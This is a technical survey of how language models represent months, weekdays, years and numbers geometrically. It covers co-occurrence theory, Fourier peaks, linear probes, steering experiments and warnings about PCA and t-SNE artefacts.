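If the ring came only from months that occur near each other, erasing those pairs should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes their whole block of $M$ zero. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words, the months still formed a ring in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the original co-occurrence values. (The PCA left out May.)

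They describe this as removing all sentences that contain two months, but the edit is milder. Deleting those sentences would also remove co-occurrences between months and other words, and it would make pairs of months rarer than chance, while the edit leaves them at chance.

The rest of the vocabulary still contains the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so each month keeps a seasonal profile. Karkada and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and the months still formed a ring. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months appeared in no clear order.

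Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words at once. An eigenvalue that reflects $N$ seasonal words grows in proportion to $N$, but the months' own block has only 144 entries, so changing it can shift the leading eigenvectors only slightly when $N$ is large. This works only if the embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, because with as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the erased block exactly.

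This implies that a transformer's ring of months doesn't depend on lists of months in the training text. It also makes the theory harder to test by removing data, since one would have to remove seasonal patterns across the whole vocabulary.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a line or ring to other symmetries. Mathematicians describe a symmetry with a group, which is a set of moves that one can combine and undo. For the months, the moves are shifts along the calendar. If a group's moves leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the embeddings consist of that group's basic patterns. Sines and cosines are the simplest case of these patterns.

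The musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. The moves are transposition, which shifts all notes by the same interval, and inversion, which turns a chord upside down and so exchanges major and minor. A matrix that stays the same under both moves explains 82% of the variation in the real matrix, with 19 free values instead of 300. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.

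The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one for major chords and one for minor. Neighbours on the main ring are a fifth apart (seven semitones, like C and G) rather than a semitone, because the strongest wave completes five cycles in an octave. Each semitone turns it by 150 degrees, so seven semitones turn it by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. The order on a ring therefore depends on which items occur together, and needn't match the order in which people number them. The chord vectors had a cosine of 0.98 with their predicted positions, but Storan and colleagues computed those vectors directly from the matrix, so most of the agreement follows from the matrix's symmetry.

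For stars and constellations, the moves are rotations of the sky, and the patterns are spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest patterns give each object's position on a globe, and the next five add finer variation across it. Storan and colleagues used published activations for 188 objects and found these patterns in the right order in five of seven language models. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between actual and predicted positions on the globe was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the objects were shuffled.

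Word counts from four star-observing guides gave a weaker version, with an average cosine of 0.55 against 0.22. That comparison is somewhat generous, because these were the four of 24 astronomy books in which co-occurrence already tracked distance in the sky. Storan and colleagues had no co-occurrence counts for the models, so they used the dot products of the activations instead. This shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that it came from word counts.

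### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues explain the curves without using word counts. They assume that each value of a concept, such as a date, has its own direction, and that for nearby values the cosine falls with the square of the distance between them, roughly as $1-c\,\delta^2$ for a distance $\delta$. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine. A small step $\delta$ in the concept therefore has length

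$$\sqrt{2-2(1-c\,\delta^2)} = \sqrt{2c}\;\delta .$$

Distance along the curve, measured by adding up many small steps, is proportional to distance in the concept, however much the curve bends. The straight-line distance between two points on the curve need not be proportional. To measure distance along the curve, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and took the shortest path through the links.

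In one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the 365 dates of the year lay along a curve, and distance along it had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Colour names in the same model formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, though the evidence for even spacing was weaker.

The years in GPT-2 were in the right order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Modell and colleagues placed each year at $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and got a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They tried the logarithm only after even spacing had failed, so the close fit needs checking on another model.

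The two accounts differ most on why the curves bend. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending through more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of a date or year with a single linear step. Karkada and colleagues explain the bends as higher-frequency waves that the word counts produce anyway. Both could be right, since later layers can use bends that come from word counts. *From data statistics to feature geometry*, a 2026 paper by Prieto and colleagues that Karkada and colleagues cite, found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia. Its autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, learned circular representations by doing something close to PCA, which supports the account based on word statistics.

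### Where the symmetry fails

"May" is the clearest exception among the months because it is also a common verb. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the PCA axes for their word embeddings. In a language model given only a month's name, May stayed out of place at every layer. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through successive layers. A row of an input matrix has no context, so an input plot will probably show May off the ring.

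The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that pairs of them don't behave like other pairs the same distance apart. GPT-2's logarithmic spacing suggests a broader irregularity of the same kind, in which a ten-year gap doesn't mean the same thing throughout the century.

Tokenization can add patterns of its own. Karkada and colleagues took their activations from Gemma 2 2B, which splits years into single digits. Years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, therefore have similar activations, which produce additional bright diagonals in the heatmap.

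The simple version of the theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia about half are negative. The word embeddings then follow a version of $M$ with every eigenvalue made positive. Karkada and colleagues report that their formulas still give the right frequencies and relative amplitudes but usually not the right overall scale.

Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because these families of words have such a symmetry, and they add that many others will not.

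### Waves across the number tokens

The patterns in number tokens are hard to see in a scatter plot, and researchers look for them with a Fourier transform. One takes the embeddings of the integers 0 to $N-1$ in numerical order. Each column of this table is then a sequence of $N$ values, like a recording made at $N$ moments. The transform measures how much of each column follows a wave with $k$ cycles over the whole range, and the length of the result combines the columns:

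$$V_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} E[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad S_k = \lVert V_k\rVert .$$

The spectrum is a plot of $S_k$ for $k$ from 1 to $N/2$. The value at $k=0$ reflects only the average vector, and values above $N/2$ repeat the lower half in reverse. A peak at $k$ means that part of the embedding repeats every $N/k$ numbers. With the numbers 0 to 999, a peak at $k=100$ means a period of 10, and a peak at $k=500$ means a period of 2, which separates even from odd numbers. Choosing a multiple of 10 for $N$ helps, because otherwise the period-10 wave doesn't fit a whole number of times and its peak spreads over several values of $k$.

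Random rows provide a baseline for such a spectrum. If they had 1,600 independent columns, the number of columns in GPT-2 XL, their values of $S_k$ would vary by only about 1% from one $k$ to another. Shuffling the order of the numbers gives a similar baseline from the real rows.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, which has single tokens for the integers up to 520. They found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and their experiments indicated that the model uses such waves when it adds. The period of 2.5 fits with the others because any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can contain only waves that complete one to five cycles in ten. These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and the peaks match four of the five. The embeddings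 therefore contain information about the last digit, although a token such as "93" reaches the model as a single index with no digits in it.

The peaks in the published spectrum more likely come from ordinary text than from addition problems. The spectrum is from a copy of GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on addition, but other pre-trained models had similar peaks, and the same architecture trained from scratch on the addition problems had no such peaks. A t-SNE map of GPT-2's number tokens grouped them by size and by whether they were multiples of ten, but it couldn't have shown the four periods.

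The exponential formula for months and years can't produce these peaks, because its amplitudes only fall as frequency rises. In the co-occurrence theory, a peak at a period of 10 would require $C$ to have bumps too, with numbers ten apart occurring together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. That is plausible for round numbers such as 20, 30 and 40, but the symmetry would require it to be just as true of 23, 33 and 43. Karkada and colleagues did not test number tokens.

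In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They applied PCA and then a Fourier transform, and ranked the frequencies by strength. The top 63 frequencies were the same in every model. By comparison, two random selections of 63 out of 500 would share about eight.

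They picked 63 because it was the longest list on which all the models agreed, so the number has no special meaning. The models agreed less on the baseline, a set of other tokens they share. Those tokens have no natural order, though, so a transform across them is hard to interpret.

Štefánik and colleagues also compared pairwise similarities between models, much as Lee and colleagues did within model families. This comparison doesn't depend on order, and it supports the result. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on random tokens, although some of the Phi models were less well aligned with the rest. Numbers may therefore be an exception to the weak agreement between the input matrices of the larger Llama 3 models.

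For six models, they also looked for the waves in activations, with a probe that gives each integer $n$ from 0 to 999 a score made of sine waves:

$$\text{score}(n)=\sum_j z_j\,a_j\sin(\varphi_j+f_jn).$$

Each $z_j$ is a linear function of the activation, and training sets the amplitude $a_j$, the phase $\varphi_j$ and the frequency $f_j$. The probe outputs the integer with the highest score. Štefánik and colleagues tested it in ordinary text, on numbers they had left out of its training. An unrestricted probe with separate weights for each integer could not identify these numbers, but this one can if the waves continue smoothly between the numbers it was trained on. It was right more than 80% of the time at most layers, and most of the exceptions were first or last layers.

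The same probe worked on months and weekdays. Trained on eleven months and tested on the twelfth, it placed 11 of the 12 correctly in all six models, and with weekdays it placed 6 of 7. These are its best scores on the held-out items, so they are somewhat optimistic. The one miss was always the first item, even when the researchers reversed the order so that December or Sunday came first. They suspect the probe has a blind spot at zero, in which case the misses would not be evidence about how the models represent January or Monday.

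## Does a visible shape mean that the model uses it?

A plot in which the number tokens form a ring, ordered by last digit, could support any of three claims.

1. **Present:** the ring is in the vectors themselves and not just in the plot.
2. **Decodable:** a probe can read the last digit from a number's vector, including for numbers left out of the probe's training.
3. **Used:** the model computes with the ring, so changing it changes the model's answers in a predictable way.

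The claims that a shape is present, that it is decodable and that the model uses it each need their own evidence. Studies of numbers, months and weekdays have found some shapes that are present but not decodable, and others that are decodable but not used in the way they suggest.

### Peaks without readable remainders

The periodic peaks that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL's number tokens are widespread. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear), and in the classical word vectors GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared even without a model, when Fu and colleagues replaced each number's vector with the number's frequency in the training text. These peaks presumably arise because people write round numbers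 more often.

To find out whether the remainders are decodable, they trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The tokenizer has one token for each integer from 0 to 999. A linear probe then had to predict a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its token embedding. For $T=10$ the remainder is the last digit, and for $T=2$ it shows whether the number is even or odd. The score is Cohen's kappa,

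$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A $\kappa$ of 85% for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | $\kappa$, even or odd | $\kappa$, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) | Yes | 95% | 78% |
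| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Token frequencies alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's vectors have more power at period 10 than the transformer's, yet a linear probe can't read the last digit from them.

Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Group the $N$ numbers by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the group with remainder $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. If $T$ divides $N$, the spectrum $S_k$ satisfies

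$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} S_{\ell N/T}^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the power at period $T$ and its overtones, and the right side measures how far apart the group averages are. If the power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and logistic regression, the kind of linear probe used here, does no better than chance. Some power at these frequencies is therefore necessary for the probe to work.

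A peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the last digit, because groups with different averages can still overlap. Suppose each number's embedding is a single value, its last digit plus the number formed by its other digits, so that 237 becomes 7 + 23 = 30. This is a special case of the construction in Fu and colleagues' proof. The spectrum has a peak at period 10 about ten times as high as the neighbouring frequencies. But 300, 291, 282 and so on down to 219 also become 30, and each of these ten numbers has a different last digit. The best possible probe would be right 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Dividing the number formed by the other digits by 1,000, so that 237 becomes 7.023, leaves the power at period 10 unchanged but makes the last digit perfectly readable.

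The difference lies in the scatter within each group. Let $S_B$ be the covariance matrix of the group averages and $S_W$ the covariance matrix of the numbers around their own group's average. Along a direction $v$, the groups are easy to separate if

$$\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v}$$

is large. For the last digit, the highest value of this ratio was about a hundred times lower in the LSTM than in the transformer. A spectrum can't show the difference because it adds up the power from all coordinates and so discards information about direction.

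The LSTM's failure depended on its lack of residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer. When Fu and colleagues added them, $\kappa$ rose from chance to 85% for even or odd and to 39% for the last digit.

The choice of probe also affects whether information counts as decodable. In the transformer, $\kappa$ was 85.4% for the last digit but only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for the remainder has to group numbers ending in 3 with numbers ending in 8, which may be difficult if they lie in different parts of the space.

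### What makes the remainders readable?

Fu and colleagues then retrained the transformer with one feature of its training data changed at a time.

| Change to the training data | $\kappa$, last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight number tokens within reach of one another | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No number token within reach of another | 45.0% |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
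| Number sequences swapped with those from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

All these models had nearly the same spectrum. Replacing numbers at random preserves only their frequencies, so frequencies alone are enough to produce the peaks, but not to make remainders readable. The large drop in readability after swapping suggests that the words around a number matter, and the drop after isolating the numbers suggests that other numbers nearby matter too.

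The optimiser also had an effect, but its direction differed between the two models. The transformer reached 85.4% with Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, and 72.1% with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Mamba-2 reached 76.7% with Muon and 80.1% with AdamW. The spectra again hardly differed.

In models trained only on addition, the outcome depended on the tokenizer. When it split numbers of up to nine digits into groups of three, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000. For example, 700 plus 600 gives 300 and a carry of 1. Probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from these models almost perfectly. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the task no longer involved remainders, the peaks varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. This may be why Zhou and colleagues found no such peaks in a model trained from scratch on addition.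 In base 15, the probes could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, so the periods come from the number system.

For published models, the peaks are a better guide than the LSTM result might suggest. Fu and colleagues probed the embeddings of eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and $\kappa$ was at least 98.4% in all of them for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, $\kappa$ was at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84.4%.

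The evidence that readable remainders help a model calculate is only weak. When both transformers were trained further on addition, the original learned faster than the one trained with randomly replaced numbers. But the random replacement had also removed everything else the model could have learned about particular numbers, so the remainders may not be the reason.

### Changing the circle and checking the answer

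Evidence that a model uses a shape has to come from interventions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports early interventions on the weekday and month circles.

They first asked whether a circle is a single two-dimensional feature. A flat plot could also show two unrelated features, such as latitude and longitude, or several features that never occur together, such as different dog breeds. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes can split it into statistically independent parts or parts that never occur together. Points spread evenly around a circle pass this test, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values.

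They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions that require counting forwards through the days or months, and intervened on the circles in the activations. They concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Such an intervention shows that later layers read the day or month from the circle. It shows less about what the model does with the day or month afterwards, which became the main point of dispute.

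For numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the calculation itself. They found that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of several periods. The models then add with what is known as the Clock algorithm, which combines two angles through identities such as

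$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15.

A model could also add by combining distances along the straight part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that using the circles is more accurate, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. Their preliminary results in one model, GPT-J, support this, since noise in its straight-line representation would make adding distances considerably less accurate.

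### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the route between two points on a circle matters as well as the points. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the activation curve or a straight line.

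Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. On a flat, evenly spaced ring, the midpoint of the straight line between Tuesday and Friday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are, so the information that separates the days is weak there.

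They repeated the experiment with months, letters and people's ages. The table shows how well distances between activations, measured along each route, correlate with distances along the output curve. It also shows how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, where lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curve | Straying, straight line |
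|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than a straight line was. For weekdays, the paths matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the line. For ages, the match was looser, with 0.47 for the paths and 0.24 for the line.

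This is strong evidence that the late curve controls the output. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the curve there represents answers, not the days named in the questions, so the result doesn't show how the model got from "four days after Monday" to Friday.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by turning the month into a number, adding in base 10 and converting the sum back, rather than by rotating around the ring of months or days, as one might expect. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February.

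To find where the model does the addition, they copied parts of its activations from one question to another. For questions about months, they searched for eight directions in which they could swap one piece of information without disturbing the rest. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token of the question, copying the starting month or the number of months worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward sub-block of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be copied instead. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that sub-block. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

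The ring for the starting month or day was visible at that word's token throughout the layers. But the model does the addition at the last token, where probes found no reliable ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

Copying the answer directions between different kinds of question gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied them from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", and it was about as accurate as on ordinary month questions. When they copied them from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14. The output was never a month, and in more than 60% of cases it was the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different outputs, although both stand for March.

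Llama often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. It answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the step was at most twelve months, and most of its errors were on questions that run past December. For longer steps, such as "twenty months after October", copying the activation from a wrongly answered question into an addition problem still produced the right number (here 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

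This addition still involves circles, but the circles represent numbers. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the sub-block, about 0.2% of the total, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the sub-block to zero cut it only to 86%.

The periods complement each other. The circle with a period of 100 separates 12 from 22, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circle with a period of 2 puts neighbouring sums on opposite sides, but 12 and 22 in the same place. Switching off just the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

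They also trained probes to find these circles in ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal radius, so they note that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

The results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. Llama may get the number 8 from August's place on the month ring, in which case changing the ring would change the answer even though the addition happens elsewhere. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

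As in the Othello example, the wrong labels can hide the relevant shape. The layer-18 activations may show no ring in a plot coloured by the answer's month, but they do show one when projected onto the right plane and coloured by the last digit of the sum.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays has infinitely many points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether a model uses those points. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and fitted the curve as Wurgaft and colleagues did, but intervened much earlier.

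Their main experiment used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", with each of the seven days. They moved the activation of the day's token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output changed very little near each day and quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. On the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues, early steering also produced a staircase and late steering a smooth curve. The smoothness in the earlier study therefore seems to depend on intervening close to the output.

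Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the layer-28 activation $h_{28}$ responds to very small changes in the layer-2 activation $x$. They summarised all directions of change in one number, the norm of the matrix of derivatives:

$$\lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b}\left(\frac{\partial h_{28,a}}{\partial x_b}\right)^2}.$$

On a map of the plane around the ring, this number has seven minima, one at each day. Areas of low sensitivity extend inwards and outwards from the days like spokes. Earlier research found that activations from ordinary text often lie where small changes have little effect, so Gupta and colleagues take the minima as a sign that the model has seven separate states.

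The size of the effect depends on the direction. The table compares the sensitivity between days with the sensitivity at the days themselves.

| Model | Small steps along the ring | All directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

The staircase is clear in Llama and Mistral, but the seven minima in the overall measure are shallow even in Llama and barely visible in GPT-2 XL.

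Engels and colleagues found that phrases for early times move a day's activation towards the previous day and phrases for late times move it towards the next, so the space between two days might represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring covered the whole week evenly, an hour would take up about 2.1 degrees, so the largest shift would correspond to only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

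They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday halfway towards a neighbouring day, which would be 12 hours on a continuous clock. The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama represents the time of day in the activation for "Wednesday", but almost entirely outside the weekday ring.

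The gaps might also represent uncertainty between two days. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring but stayed lined up with one day or the other. A plot of averages alone could have wrongly suggested that the gap represents uncertainty, because averaging the two groups would have put a point there, where few of the individual activations were.

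Finally, they looked for anything else in ordinary text that might fill the gaps. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. In the rest, activations for the same day were widely scattered, typically by 0.65 times the ring's radius. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared.

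The context had therefore mostly moved all seven days together without rotating the ring. Subtracting the average wouldn't have hidden a rotation, because rotating seven points around their centre doesn't change their average.

Gupta and colleagues claim only that the spaces between the days do not seem to represent anything, not that the ring is an illusion. They list several reasons for caution. The high sensitivity between days might partly reflect how they drew the curve. Changes in the scores of the weekday tokens account for much of the staircase, although a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those tokens. It isn't yet clear why activations tend to lie in areas of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. Weekdays are also naturally separate, so the result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

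### Applying the results to input embeddings

*Convergent Evolution* tests the token embeddings directly, but its 300-million-parameter models use the same matrix for input and output, so the remainders that can be read from it could come from either role. The intervention studies of months and weekdays use activations in context, so they are only indirect evidence about plots of input embeddings. For example, the ring that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 represents the answer to a question, which no row of the input matrix contains. A ring in the input matrix would show that the information is available to the first layer, but not that a later layer performs addition by moving around the ring.

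The input matrix has no rows for points between Monday and Tuesday, so a curve that joins their dots in an input plot shows only the order of the days. Of these interventions, the steering at layer 2 is the closest to the input, but earlier layers have already altered the vector by then.

A direct test would remove the last digit's average effect from the input rows by subtracting $\mu_r-\mu$ from every row whose number ends in $r$. All ten groups would then have the same average, which removes all the power at period 10 and its overtones. If the model then made more addition mistakes than after random edits of the same size, that would be evidence that it uses this part of the input embeddings. In a tied model, the edit would have to apply only to the input copy of the matrix, because otherwise it would also change the scores of the possible answers.

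## When does the plotting method create or hide structure?

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all discard information and distort what remains. PCA tends to turn gradual sequences into waves, while t-SNE and UMAP tend to turn uneven clouds of points into separate clusters. A ring of months may therefore be an artefact of PCA, and a cluster of animals may be an artefact of t-SNE or UMAP, so the two need different checks.

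### Waves from a random walk

A random walk takes each step in a random direction, so it contains no rhythm or concept. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated what PCA produces from one. They wanted to interpret plots of a network's weights during training, but the result holds for any sequence of vectors built this way.

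If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to one another. The dot products between the walk's $n$ points then form a matrix whose inverse is very simple. It has 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere, apart from small differences at the ends. Multiplying this inverse by a wave $\cos\theta t$, with $\theta = \pi k/n$, gives

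$$2\cos\theta t - \cos\theta(t-1) - \cos\theta(t+1) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\,\cos\theta t .$$

The multiplication only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector, and the walk's coordinates along component $k$ follow it. The variance of the component is proportional to the inverse of the scale factor, which for a long walk gives it a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance |
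|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% |

Plotting the second component against the first gives a horseshoe, and other pairs give other Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the rest are still waves.

PCA can also produce waves when no individual coordinate oscillates. In *Notes*, part of the documentation for an R package about PCA, Hanson (2024) repeats Shinn's warning about "phantom oscillations" in data that may be shifted in time or space. For example, suppose each coordinate of a position embedding rises and falls only once, and the peaks are spread evenly over the positions. Similarity between positions then depends only on their distance apart, so the principal components are waves. Geneticists once interpreted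 waves in PCA maps of human genes as traces of particular migrations, though the patterns resemble what PCA produces from any gradual variation across space.

The waves correctly describe the walk, which curves through many dimensions, but they don't show that the data have a periodic pattern or that the model needs one.

### Testing the curves for years, months and positions

The horseshoe of years doesn't rule out a random walk. For a sequence with two ends, the co-occurrence theory predicted components with about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles, which would be hard to distinguish by eye from a random walk's 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The bend and the ripples add little to the information in the order of the years. PCA isn't given that order, and would not put the years in sequence unless neighbouring years had similar vectors.

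The ring of months is better evidence of real structure. In a random walk from January to December, the squared distance between two months grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, so December ends up furthest from January, whereas in the ring the two are neighbours.

GPT-2's positional helix also has features that a random walk lacks. Two of its components have the same period, while a random walk's components all have different periods. Similarity between positions falls with distance and then rises again, whereas the squared distance in a random walk only grows. The share of variance is weaker evidence because the figures are close. The first three components hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2's position matrix and would hold about 83% in a random walk.

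The best control is a set of simulated random walks with the same number of points and dimensions as the real data, processed the same way. Simulation is safer than the formula for GPT-2, which has 1,024 positions in 768 dimensions, because the derivation assumes far more dimensions than steps.

A plain walk wanders ever further from its start. For vectors that stay within a limited region, a walk with a pull towards the centre is a closer match:

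$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the random step. Once the walk has settled down, the correlation between points $m$ steps apart is $(1-\alpha)^m$. If neighbouring vectors have a centred cosine of 0.99, then $\alpha$ should be 0.01. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that this process also produces waves, with the variance spread more evenly over the first few.

The control should match only the similarity between neighbours. If it matched the whole curve of similarity against distance, the noise would include the helix's long-range rise and would also pass the test.

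### What a PCA plot can hide

A single outlier can determine the first axis of a PCA plot. In a plot of $n$ vectors, an outlier at distance $R$ from the mean adds about $R^2/n$ to the variance in its direction, so the effect is largest when $n$ is small. With 100 tokens whose largest variance is otherwise 4, an outlier more than about 20 units from the mean is enough to set the first axis, and the other 99 points shrink into a clump.

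Long vectors can dominate a plot in the same way, so Ning and colleagues often scale all vectors to length one. They plotted sequence positions with and without scaling. GPT-2's plots looked nearly identical, and LLaMA's were slightly clearer with scaling. Drawing both versions is an easy way to check whether a pattern depends on scaling.

Skipping the centring step can make a plot look more informative than it is. Uncentred PCA uses $C + \mu\mu^{\top}$ instead of the covariance $C$, where $\mu$ is the average vector. If all the vectors have the same length, $\mu$ accounts for a share of their total squared length equal to their average cosine. SmolLM2's tokens have an average cosine of 0.45, so with equal lengths the first uncentred axis would hold at least 45% of the total, mostly reflecting what the tokens have in common.

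Structure can also lie in a component that the plot omits. Suppose singular and plural nouns differ by 1 on average along some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, and that two unrelated directions each have a standard deviation of 5. The direction that separates the groups has a variance of only 0.26, compared with 25 for each of the others. A plot of the first two principal components keeps 99.5% of the variance but shows singular and plural nouns mixed together.

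Projecting the nouns onto the difference between the two group averages would reveal the separation, but using labels to choose a direction can also produce separation from noise. In 768 dimensions, some direction will almost always split two groups perfectly if they total 769 tokens or fewer, even if the labels are random. Separation in such a projection is therefore convincing only for tokens that weren't used to choose the direction.

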